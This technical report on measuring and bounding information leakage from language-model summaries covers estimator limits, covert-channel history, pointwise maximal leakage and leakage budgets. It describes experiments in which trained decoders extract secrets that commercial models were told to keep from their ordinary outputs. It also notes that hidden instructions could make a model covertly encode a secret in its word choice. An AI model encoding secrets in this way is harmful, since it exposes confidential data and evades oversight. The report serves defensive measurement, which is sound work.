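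Issa and colleagues add that most of these samples serve to avoid overestimating the leakage. If the estimate only has to avoid being too low, the number of outputs no longer matters, and about 87,000 runs would be enough for the eight firms at the same accuracy. But the resulting upper bound is uninformative for free text if no summary ever repeats. For each summary, their estimator finds the highest frequency with which any one firm's memo produced it, then adds these frequencies up. Without repeats, the total is about 8 and the estimate is 3 bits, the most that can leak with eight firms, however much the model actually leaks.

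Lower bounds have a limit too. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound on Shannon leakage and is right at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the system. They prove that, with probability at least 96 percent, the figure it returns is no more than:

2 ln N + 5 nats

A nat is 1.44 bits, so a million samples can guarantee at most about 47 bits. The proof uses the birthday problem. If there are many more than N² rare values, N samples probably won't contain any of them twice. The sample then looks much the same whether the number of rare values is a modest multiple of N² or far larger, so a method that has to be right in both cases must assume the smaller number.

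This contradicted a published theorem that MINE, a popular neural-network method for estimating mutual information, gives accurate results from a manageable number of samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in the theorem's proof.

The limit hardly matters for short secrets, since even 50 samples can guarantee up to 18.5 bits, more than a four-digit PIN contains. But it rules out large guarantees about a whole document, where guaranteeing 2,490 bits of leakage would take more than 10^370 samples. The limit also assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the secrets are distributed. A tester who draws 100-bit keys at random does know the distribution, and can show nearly 100 bits of leakage if a decoder recovers the key in each of a few hundred tests.

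### Why passing a test does not prove a ceiling

Two hypothetical sanitizer models write 150-token paragraphs about the takeover. The first chooses its wording at random, without regard to the target, so it leaks nothing. The second uses a random assignment of every possible paragraph to one of the eight firms, and writes only paragraphs assigned to the true target. A reader who knows the assignment can name the target every time, so this model leaks all 3 bits.

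In both cases, a tester who doesn't know the division sees paragraphs that never repeat and show no pattern linking them to the targets. The tester couldn't distinguish the two models even with a trillion samples. A real model is unlikely to behave like the second one by accident. But hidden instructions could make a model use a secret key to encode the target in its choice of synonyms, and a decoder trained without the key might not detect the leak.

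Tests can therefore refute a claimed ceiling, but they can't establish one for free text without further assumptions. A decoder that reliably names the target 30 percent of the time disproves a claim that readers can do so at most 20 percent of the time. If the decoder is right only 13 percent of the time, the claim could still be false, because a better decoder might do much better. One solution is to reduce the number of possible outputs, as a form does. Another is to assume that no real reader will outdo the best decoder tried. This may be reasonable for colleagues reading a memo, but the ceiling then depends on that assumption.

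In *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, Hu, Yu and Wang (2026) describe their system, which removes sensitive details from a request and has a local model try to recover them before sending the request to a commercial model. They state that their bounds "certify leakage, never safety", so they add fixed filters, a second test by stronger attackers and human review.

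The final test found no literal leaks in 160 cases with two strong attackers. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 1.9 percent, and a third attacker might do better. The test also covers only details that the system has recognised as sensitive. In one dataset it recognised 95.1 percent of them, so the other 4.9 percent could leak without affecting the measured score.

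### Eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on the text of eight commercial models. They put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and then made 18 kinds of harmless requests, including lists of random numbers, recipes with exact measurements, quizzes and made-up sports results. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

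For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each request. They trained the decoders, most of which were small language models, on 80 percent of the secrets, tuned them on 10 percent and tested them on the other 10 percent. As a check, they trained the same decoders on shuffled labels and found almost no advantage over guessing.

A two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. The table shows the reader's remaining uncertainty, measured with the decoder's probabilities, for seven of the models. The last column is 6.64 bits minus this uncertainty, which is a lower bound on Shannon leakage, apart from sampling error.

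| Model | Uncertainty left | Leakage at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 bits | 0.12 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 0.02 bits |

These are the highest results for each model, because the researchers picked the request, decoder and number of replies that revealed the most. They are also lower bounds, and some are very loose. For Grok 4, the best decoder got 94.5 percent of the digits right, so it must have got the whole number right at least 89 percent of the time. Fano's inequality, which links errors to entropy, then gives a Shannon leakage of at least 5.4 bits, not 1.43. The decoders' guesses were evidently much better than the probabilities they assigned to those guesses.

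For four-digit numbers, the best decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 identified the whole number 44 percent of the time from replies to fixed requests. This rose to 82 percent when the attacker could follow up, for example by asking for random numbers that start with the digits already guessed. Leakage rose only from 12.1 to 13.0 bits, out of a possible 13.3. The results from fixed requests are more relevant to summaries because a reader usually can't ask the model for another one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, success fell from 44 to 23 percent when the attacker could follow up.

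#### The resistant models

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked almost nothing about two-digit numbers and nothing detectable about longer ones. A lack of training data for the decoders is unlikely to explain this. For the models that leaked, the decoders stopped improving after 200 to 400 different secrets, while for these two they never got above chance, even as the training data increased.

These models still leaked one-digit secrets. The best decoder identified the digit 99 percent of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 percent of the time for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For GPT-5.4 nano, some decoders trained under one confidentiality instruction and tested under others left more than 10 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number, which is more than someone who had never seen the text would have. This means these decoders failed, so the result is not evidence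 that the text is safe.

#### Ordinary requests

The near-absence of leakage from open-ended requests, mentioned earlier, may not be reassuring for summaries. Fairoze and colleagues also tested a one-digit secret with 178 requests that people had made to ChatGPT. They removed every digit from the replies, so the decoders could not simply find the secret and had to rely on the replies' length, style or meaning.

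In 80 test cases, a decoder that compared meanings identified the secret digit 61 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, a leakage of 2.6 out of a possible 3.3 bits. For GPT-5.4, the most accurate decoder used the length of the replies and was right 41 percent of the time. Even for GPT-5.4 nano, the best decoder was right 26 percent of the time. The digit had nothing to do with the requests, so it must have influenced properties of the text that a person checking for leaks would not think to examine.

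#### A judge that reads for meaning

A language-model judge can miss much of the leakage that a trained decoder detects. Fairoze and colleagues tested how well each could tell from an email or other routine text whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a particular fact about the user in its context. They measured each method's *advantage*, the share of present facts it detects minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reports. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, and the judge's was 0.058.

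For a yes-or-no secret, maximal leakage is at least log₂(1 + advantage), so these figures give lower bounds of 0.40 and 0.08 bits. The decoder detected 64 percent of the present facts but wrongly reported 32 percent of the absent ones. When the researchers adjusted the decoder to match the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, it detected 14 percent of the present facts, compared with the judge's 8 percent.

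One email explaining changes in productivity mentioned that the user had taken four days off to attend court, and both methods detected this. Only the decoder detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email didn't mention. The decoder raises false alarms, so this one detection could be luck, but the difference in advantage between the methods is an average over 15 facts.

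#### What a decoder costs

Ten thousand queries, the full budget for two-digit secrets, cost $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $134 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose price includes long hidden reasoning. An attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against every user of the same model. The decoders worked without retraining when the confidentiality instructions were reworded, although leakage fell sharply for some models when the wording was casual. Decoders trained on one model worked only partly on others, so a tester should train the decoder on output from the model that will write the summaries.

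### Secret words in stories

The story experiment by Holtzman and West (May 2026) used no trained decoder, only a second language model that matched a word to one of two stories. With two stories to choose from, a success rate of s gives a min-entropy leakage of log₂(2s) and a Shannon leakage of at least 1 minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability s:

| Writer | Reader | Right answers | Min-entropy leakage | Shannon leakage |
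|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.67 bits | 0.26 bits |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.63 bits | 0.23 bits |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.7% | 0.79 bits | 0.43 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.22 bits | 0.02 bits |
| GPT-5.4, told to avoid all associations | GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.87 bits | 0.57 bits |

All these figures are lower bounds on leakage, which can be at most 1 bit here. The second and third rows use the same stories and differ only in the reader. DeepSeek V3.2 was generally a weaker reader than Claude Sonnet 4.6. It matched Sonnet's stories to the right word 56.7 percent of the time, while Sonnet matched them 70.5 percent of the time. Testing with only the weaker reader would have made these stories look nearly safe.

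In the last two rows, the reader did worse than chance. This is also leakage, because anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the answers, and the table counts these answers as reversed. The pattern arises because a model trying hard to avoid a subject writes about something conspicuously far from it. For example, one model told to hide "patience" wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The stricter instruction raised GPT-5.4's min-entropy leakage from 0.22 to 0.87 bits.

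The secret's position also mattered. When Holtzman and West put the word in the user's message instead of the system's standing instructions, success with DeepSeek's stories rose to 93.6 percent, or 0.90 bits of leakage. A restricted document that an application pastes into the user's message would be exposed in the same way.

Each percentage in the table is less certain than its 420 comparisons suggest, because those comparisons are all the pairings of only 15 stories, in both orders and with both words as the target. One unusually revealing story affects 56 of them. Results for other sets of words support the general finding, though randomly chosen nouns leaked less, with success for Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 78 to 63 percent.

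The result in bits also depends heavily on the candidate set. In a separate test, the reader could name any word and had up to 20 guesses. It found Claude Opus 4.6's word in 14 of 30 trials. If there were 10,000 equally likely words, 20 blind guesses would succeed 0.2 percent of the time, so the leakage is about 7.9 bits. Choosing between two of the same model's stories gave only 0.64 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. The 7.9-bit figure is rough because words like "lighthouse" and "violin" are more obvious guesses than most.

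### Asking a second model to predict the document

All these tests need a list of secrets. A method that researchers use to evaluate summaries doesn't. It measures how much a summary helps another language model predict the whole document. In 1998, Hovy and Lin proposed a version for people, the *Shannon Game*. One person guesses a document letter by letter after reading it, another after reading only a summary, and a third without reading either. The better the summary, the fewer guesses the second person needs.

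Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the people with GPT-2, an early language model. They define the *information difference* as:

ID = I(D) − I(D|S)

I(D) is the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-2 assigns to the document D, and I(D|S) is the same quantity with the summary S placed in front. In one example, a news report about a whale's record migration scores 580 by itself and 482 after a good summary, so the summary supplies 98 units. A nonsensical sentence made mostly from the report's own words still supplies 40.

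For a summary's quality, a high score is good. For leakage, it would be bad, but the score does not separate permitted content from secrets. It isn't a bound either. A model's imperfect predictions make the document seem more surprising, on average, than it is to an ideal reader. This happens both with and without the summary, so:

average estimate = true leakage + error without the summary − error with the summary

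The sector summary leaks 1.75 bits about the takeover target. The estimate is 2.25 bits if the second model's error is 0.5 bits without the summary and zero with it, and 1.25 bits if the errors are reversed. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos make the same point about any estimate that subtracts one approximate entropy from another, known as a *difference of entropies*.

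Using GPT-2 makes both kinds of error likely. It can take in only 1,024 tokens, so Egan and colleagues scored each sentence of the document separately. A name that appears in ten sentences is therefore counted as new information ten times, and a summary that mentions it gets credit each time. But if GPT-2 hasn't learned that a certain firm owns 40 container ships, a summary that mentions the ships gets little credit for revealing the firm.

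Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, estimate the mutual information between documents and summaries by converting each text into a vector that represents its meaning and fitting a smooth probability distribution to the vectors. They also prove that if the true mutual information is low, nobody can reliably answer questions about the document from the summary, provided the answers are uncertain enough to begin with. A low estimate doesn't guarantee this, because the true value may be higher. The conversion to vectors can only lose information, for instance by giving two firms in the same sector almost identical vectors, while a badly fitting distribution can make the estimate too high or too low.

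McAllester and Stratos recommend using differences of entropies to estimate large amounts of information, because guaranteed lower bounds are far too low in such cases. In their experiments, this method gave more realistic figures than the lower-bound methods. An organisation could use it to compare two sanitizer models on the same documents, but would need to check that a higher score doesn't just come from more permitted content.

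The estimate is a lower bound if the first entropy is known exactly. A tester can ensure this by drawing the secret at random from a fixed list and having the second model predict only the secret, not the whole document. The error without the summary is then zero, and any error with the summary can only lower the estimate. The 6.10 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro were calculated this way.

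## Setting a leakage limit for one or many summaries

An organisation needs a leakage limit to decide whether a summary leaks too much to release. Security engineers set such limits long before language models existed, and one of their mistakes is easy to repeat with summaries.

### Limits on covert channels

The US Department of Defense included limits on covert channels in its criteria for evaluating secure computers. *The Rainbow Books*, a series of security manuals from the National Computer Security Center, dates the first version of the criteria to August 1983. In the 1985 edition, the Department classed any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepted rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, because slowing a channel further often slowed the computer for legitimate users. It also wanted systems to be able to log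 the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

These limits make sense against a program that copies out large files. At 1 bit per second, leaking a ten-megabyte file takes two and a half years, but leaking the identity of the takeover target takes three seconds, and leaking a four-digit PIN takes fourteen.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that even a channel with zero capacity can pass a short message. In their example, the first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. Capacity is the long-run rate, so it is zero here, because the number of bits per tick falls toward zero as n grows. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero.

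They proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The system's owner decides what combination of message length, sending time and accuracy is intolerable, and can tighten these limits for more sensitive material. For the takeover memo, the message is 3 bits long, the sending time is however long the deal stays secret, and even 50% accuracy may be too high.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes *continuous-source systems* from *fixed-source systems*. A leak has to be fast enough to compromise the first kind, while a small fixed amount of information compromises the second. A memo with a short secret is a fixed source, so its leakage limit should be a total number of bits, not a rate.

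Lower limits can also slow legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update by a low-level user goes through only if every higher-level user accepts it. A high-level user can signal to the low-level user by accepting or rejecting updates, and random rejections would obscure the signal. With 13 other users, and everyone rejecting 10 percent of updates at random, their formulas give a capacity of 0.15 bits per update instead of 1, but a legitimate update then takes 4.9 attempts on average.

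### When one summary reveals everything

Suppose a sanitizer model summarizes a document that contains a four-digit code, with all 10,000 codes equally likely. In 999 summaries out of 1,000 it writes the same harmless text, and in the other one it states the code. The leakage is:

Shannon leakage = 0.001 · log₂ 10,000 = 0.013 bits

Maximal leakage = log₂(10,000 · 0.001 + 0.999) = 3.46 bits

This model would pass a limit of 0.1 bits on Shannon leakage. Maximal leakage gives more warning, but 3.46 bits may still seem tolerable for a 13.3-bit secret, because a reader's chance of guessing the code rises from 0.01 to 0.11 percent. That chance is correct before anyone sees the summary. Once a reader has a summary that discloses the code, the chance is 100 percent and all 13.3 bits have leaked. An organisation that summarizes 1,000 such documents has a 63 percent chance of disclosing at least one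 code.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define a measure that judges each output separately. For a summary y, it is:

Pointwise maximal leakage = log₂ max p(x|y) / p(x)

The maximum is over the secrets x, and p(x|y) is the reader's probability for x after seeing y. In the code example, the leakage is 13.3 bits for a summary that states the code and zero for the harmless summary. They prove that seeing summary y cannot raise the chance of correctly guessing anything that depends on the secret by more than this factor. The same limit applies to the reader's expected gain under any non-negative gain function. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) adopts the measure because the limit holds whatever the adversary's goal.

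Pointwise maximal leakage is never negative, whereas subtracting entropies can give a negative leakage for a single output. In the earlier example, the output ruled out the most likely of three values, which raised the observer's entropy and gave a leakage of −0.33 bits. The same output raised the probability of each remaining value from 1/16 to 1/2, so its pointwise maximal leakage is 3 bits.

Averaging the factors for the individual summaries gives the factor for maximal leakage. In the code example, that average is 0.001 · 10,000 + 0.999 · 1, or about 11. The average can hide large differences, as Saeidian and colleagues show with two channels. Both have three equally likely secrets, three outputs and a maximal leakage of 1 bit:

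| | Symmetric channel | Uneven channel |
|---|---|---|
| Row for the first secret | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Row for the second secret | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Row for the third secret | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Pointwise leakage of each output | 1, 1 and 1 bit | 1, 0.58 and 1.58 bits |

In the uneven channel, the third output occurs one time in six and identifies the secret with certainty.

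Pointwise maximal leakage is the right test when one disclosure, such as a patient's diagnosis or a planned takeover, would do harm that thousands of safe summaries can't make up for. Maximal leakage may be enough if a disclosure is easy to undo, for example by changing a door code. Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise measure needs a prior.

#### Allowing a small chance of failure

A limit on every possible summary may be too strict to meet. The organisation can instead require that summaries leaking more than the limit have a total probability of at most δ. The model that sometimes states the code meets a limit of zero bits with δ = 0.001, so any claim about its leakage needs to include both numbers.

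Later processing can break a δ limit. In one example from Saeidian and colleagues, five-sixths of the outputs leak 0.26 bits each and the rest leak 2 bits. The outputs are then merged under two new labels, each covering one low-leakage output and one high-leakage output, and both labels leak 0.42 bits. The worst case has improved, but every output now exceeds 0.26 bits, compared with one in six before. The organisation should therefore check the text that readers receive, after any translation or shortening. A limit on the worst output doesn't have this problem, and Saeidian and colleagues also define a variant of the δ limit that survives relabelling.

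Rare disclosures are also hard to rule out by testing. If 3,000 sampled summaries contain no disclosure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A rate just below that would still be too high for an organisation that will write tens of thousands of summaries.

#### Withholding the worst summaries

Anyone with access to token probabilities can check each summary before release. If N candidates are equally likely a priori, the pointwise leakage over the candidate set is log₂(N × largest posterior). The takeover paragraph that gave one of the eight firms a posterior of 47 percent leaks 1.91 bits by this measure. An obvious rule is to withhold any summary whose leakage exceeds the limit.

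The rule itself can reveal the secret. Suppose the takeover summary puts mining and retail in one category but names shipping separately. "Shipping" leaks 3 bits and the other summaries leak less than 1.5, so a limit of 2 bits blocks only "shipping". A refusal then appears only when the target is the shipping firm, so it leaks the same 3 bits to anyone who knows the rule.

Withholding does work for the four-digit code because the model states each code equally often, so a refusal is equally likely whatever the code is and leaks nothing. Saeidian and colleagues accept that withholding can leak information but still consider it essential to measure the leakage from individual outputs. The calculation has to include a refusal as one of those outputs.

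### How leakage adds up

A harmless summary can become part of a harmful collection. Earlier, a model wrote "software" with probability 0.51 for one firm's memo and 0.49 for another's, and otherwise wrote "technology". One summary tells the reader almost nothing. But if the model chooses the word afresh each time, a reader with many summaries can count how often each word appears:

| Summaries | Right guesses | Leakage | Sum of the separate bounds |
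|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.07 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 100 | 58% | 0.21 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.56 bits | 29 bits |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.97 bits | 286 bits |

The secret holds only 1 bit, so the last three sums are useless as limits. Adding the bounds is safe here but overestimates the leakage. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same accumulation to recover four-digit codes from about 20 lists of numbers.

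#### When the sum is valid

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* shows that the maximal leakage of two outputs together is at most the sum of their separate leakages if the outputs are independent given the secret. Independence here means that someone who knows the secret learns nothing about one output from the other.

Suppose the board's shortlist is in random order. One summary gives the target's place on it, as in the earlier example, and another gives the full list. The two summaries' bounds add up to zero, but together the summaries leak all 3 bits. The condition fails because both summaries depend on the order of the shortlist, which the target doesn't determine.

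If the channel table has a row for every combination of target and order, the two summaries are independent given the row, so the sum is valid again. It is also very large, at 18.3 bits, with 3 from the first summary and 15.3 from the second.

Two runs of a sanitizer model on the same document are independent given the *whole* document, provided that the model samples its tokens afresh and keeps no memory of the first run. They may not be independent given only the target, because other details in the document can influence both. The organisation can therefore add up the runs' leakage bounds if they hold for every possible document, but not if they are averaged over the rest of the document.

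Another rule needs no independence:

leakage of both ≤ leakage of the first + conditional leakage of the second given the first

The conditional term is the maximal leakage of the second summary given the first, for whichever possible first summary makes that leakage highest. In the shortlist example, the two terms are 0 and 3 bits, which add up to the correct total of 3 bits.

#### Readers who compare notes

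These calculations give the same result whether one person reads two summaries or two people read one each and then talk. A limit for each reader is therefore safe only if readers can't share what they learn.

Suppose the finance team's summary gives the target's sector, with shipping and mining merged to protect their firms, and the facilities team's summary shows whether the target is listed on a stock exchange. The listed firms are the shipping firm, one of the two retail firms and two of the four software firms. Neither summary alone identifies the target, because the sector leaves at least two candidates and the listing leaves four. Together, they identify the target if it is the shipping firm, the mining firm or either retail firm, so the second summary undoes the protection from merging the sectors. The separate bounds are 1.58 and 1 bits, and the pair leaks exactly their sum, 2.58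 bits.

#### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Readers who can request further summaries can base each request on the previous answer. Such follow-up requests helped Fairoze and colleagues recover more of the secret numbers they had given Claude Opus 4.6. A bound measured for one standard instruction does not cover other requests, such as asking the model to compare the target with three named competitors.

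The bounds can still be added if each one holds for every request the reader could make and after every earlier answer. Saeidian and colleagues prove this for pointwise maximal leakage. If the first output always leaks at most ε₁ bits, and the second leaks at most ε₂ bits whatever the first was, the pair leaks at most ε₁ + ε₂ bits. The second bound must use the reader's beliefs after the first output, because the measure depends on the prior. Counting bounds meet this condition. For example, a program that lets the model answer only "yes" or "no" releases at most 1 bit per question, whatever the reader asks.

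The chance of exceeding a limit also grows with the number of summaries. If each summary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its limit, regardless of what came before, the chance that at least one of 40 summaries does so is 3.9 percent.

#### Outputs that depend on each other

In a system that produces outputs in stages, one model might summarize the memo, and another might write internal notes based on the memo and that summary. A third model, which sees only the notes, then writes a second summary. The plain sum can overstate the leakage because the notes have already lost some information about the memo.

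In *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, Makur and Singh (2025) prove an upper bound for such systems that can be lower than the plain sum. Let F₁ be the factor by which the first summary can raise the reader's chance of a correct guess, and F₂ the corresponding factor for the step from the notes to the second summary. The two summaries together can raise the chance by at most:

F₁ · F₂ − (F₂ − 1) · τ

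Here τ measures how similar the first summary and the notes, taken together, are across different secrets. It is the sum of the smallest entry in each column of their joint table, so it is 1 if all the rows are identical and 0 if every output is impossible for some secret. If both factors are 1.2 and τ is 0.8, the plain sum is 0.53 bits and the new bound is 0.36 bits.

The result is less useful for ordinary summaries. If the third model reads the memo directly, τ is zero and the bound equals the plain sum. The proof also requires that the second-largest entry of each column, added across columns, total at most 1, both for the first summary and for the step from the notes to the second summary. The noisy takeover summary does not meet this condition, because its total is 1.9. An earlier theorem on adaptive outputs covered only secrets with two possible values. Makur and Singh extend the theory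 to larger sets and find a looser condition for four secrets, but they leave open how far the condition can be relaxed in general.

### Working out a budget

When the sum is valid, the organisation can treat a total number of bits as a budget and subtract each summary's bound from it. Suppose a secret has 1,024 equally likely values and each summary has a maximal leakage of at most 0.25 bits. Forty summaries then allow up to 10 bits, enough to single out the right value:

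| Summaries released | Total bound | Highest chance of naming the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 bits | 0.12% |
| 10 | 2.5 bits | 0.55% |
| 20 | 5 bits | 3.1% |
| 30 | 7.5 bits | 18% |
| 40 | 10 bits | 100% |

The highest possible chance of guessing the secret doubles with every four summaries, so the secret still looks safe after half of them, and most of the possible damage comes at the end. A budget set in response to signs of trouble would therefore come too late.

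It is better to start from the highest chance of a correct guess that the organisation will accept:

budget = log₂(highest acceptable chance / chance before any summary)

A total leakage limit of 3.36 bits keeps the chance of naming the correct one of the 1,024 values at or below 1 percent. This allows 13 summaries at 0.25 bits each, or 40 at 0.084 bits. If the chance of naming the takeover target may rise from 1/8 to 1/4, the limit is 1 bit, or four summaries at 0.25 bits each. The acceptable chance should depend on the harm, because the harm from one leaked bit can vary greatly between facts.

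A bound of 0.25 bits is hard to guarantee, because counting outputs can't prove a limit below 1 bit and differential privacy would need an ε of about 0.17 for the whole document. Measuring an upper limit from token probabilities is more practical, though the result covers only the tested candidates and documents.

Privacy budgets have tended to grow in use. Saeidian and colleagues cite a study of Apple's data collection in which each item had a small privacy budget, but the total could reach 16 per day. In the terms used here, an ε of 16 allows up to 23 bits of leakage, a factor of nearly nine million.

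The easiest way to conserve the budget is to write one summary and give everyone the same text. Copies add no leakage, so giving forty people one summary uses 0.25 bits, while writing forty fresh summaries of the same memo may use 10. The budget applies to the secret, so a second memo about the same takeover draws on it as well. The budget doesn't reset over time. A four-digit code gets a new budget when someone replaces it with a fresh random code, but the takeover target stays the same until the deal is public or abandoned.

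Calculating the leakage of the whole collection directly can also give a much lower figure than adding the bounds for each summary. For the model that states the code once in 1,000 summaries, adding 40 separate bounds gives 138 bits, far more than the code contains. The chance that at least one of the 40 summaries states the code is 3.9 percent, which gives a maximal leakage of 8.6 bits for the collection.

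The leakage budget should include only upper bounds. If a trained decoder shows that each summary leaks at least 0.25 bits, forty summaries may leak much more than 10 bits. If the tester measures forty upper bounds separately, each with 95 percent confidence, a couple of them will probably be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all forty, the tester can measure each with 99.875 percent confidence. If all forty summaries come from the same tested channel, one measurement with 95 percent confidence is enough.

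### What a leakage statement should contain

A claim such as "this system leaks at most 0.1 bits" is impossible to check without the assumptions behind it. For the takeover memo, a complete statement might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Secret | Which of eight named firms is the target |
| Prior | Any probabilities for the eight firms, for readers with no other papers about the deal |
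| Permitted content | The sector, with shipping and mining merged |
| Visible outputs | The text or a refusal, always delivered at 9 a.m. |
| Model version and settings | A named version of an open model, with its exact instructions, temperature 1, reasoning off and no filter |
| Type of bound | Measured upper limit on conditional maximal leakage, 0.1 bits beyond the sector, on twenty test memos |
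| Confidence | 95 percent for all twenty test memos together |
| Number of releases | One summary, which any number of staff may read |

Under this limit, if the sector leaves two candidates, a reader who considers them equally likely has a 50 percent chance of naming the target before reading the summary and at most a 53.6 percent chance afterwards. The 53.6 percent is an average over the summaries the model might write, so an organisation that can't accept even one disclosure should also specify a pointwise limit and the probability of exceeding it.

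The type of bound matters as much as the number. A figure of 0.1 bits could be a proven ceiling, a measured upper limit or a decoder's lower bound, and a lower bound doesn't justify releasing anything. The 95 percent confidence also applies only to memos like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a memo that discusses a regulator's objections if none of the test memos did.

Several changes void the statement:

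- A ninth firm joins the list of candidates, since an extra row in the channel table can raise the leakage.
- The supplier updates the model, or someone rewords its instructions, changes the temperature or switches reasoning on.
- The organisation adds a filter, or an application starts showing readers something new, such as search results or the time at which the model finished.
- The permitted content changes. If readers may no longer learn the sector, what the summary reveals about it counts as leakage.
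- A reader obtains the board's shortlist or another paper that could be combined with the summary.
- The organisation releases another summary about the same target, even from a different memo.

Other changes leave the bound valid. More staff can read the same text, and someone without access to the memo can translate or shorten the text. A rumour that makes one firm seem more likely changes the reader's starting chance but not the bound, because a bound on maximal leakage holds for any prior. If the bound comes from counting the ways to fill in a fixed form, the organisation can also replace the model, as long as nobody adds a comments field.
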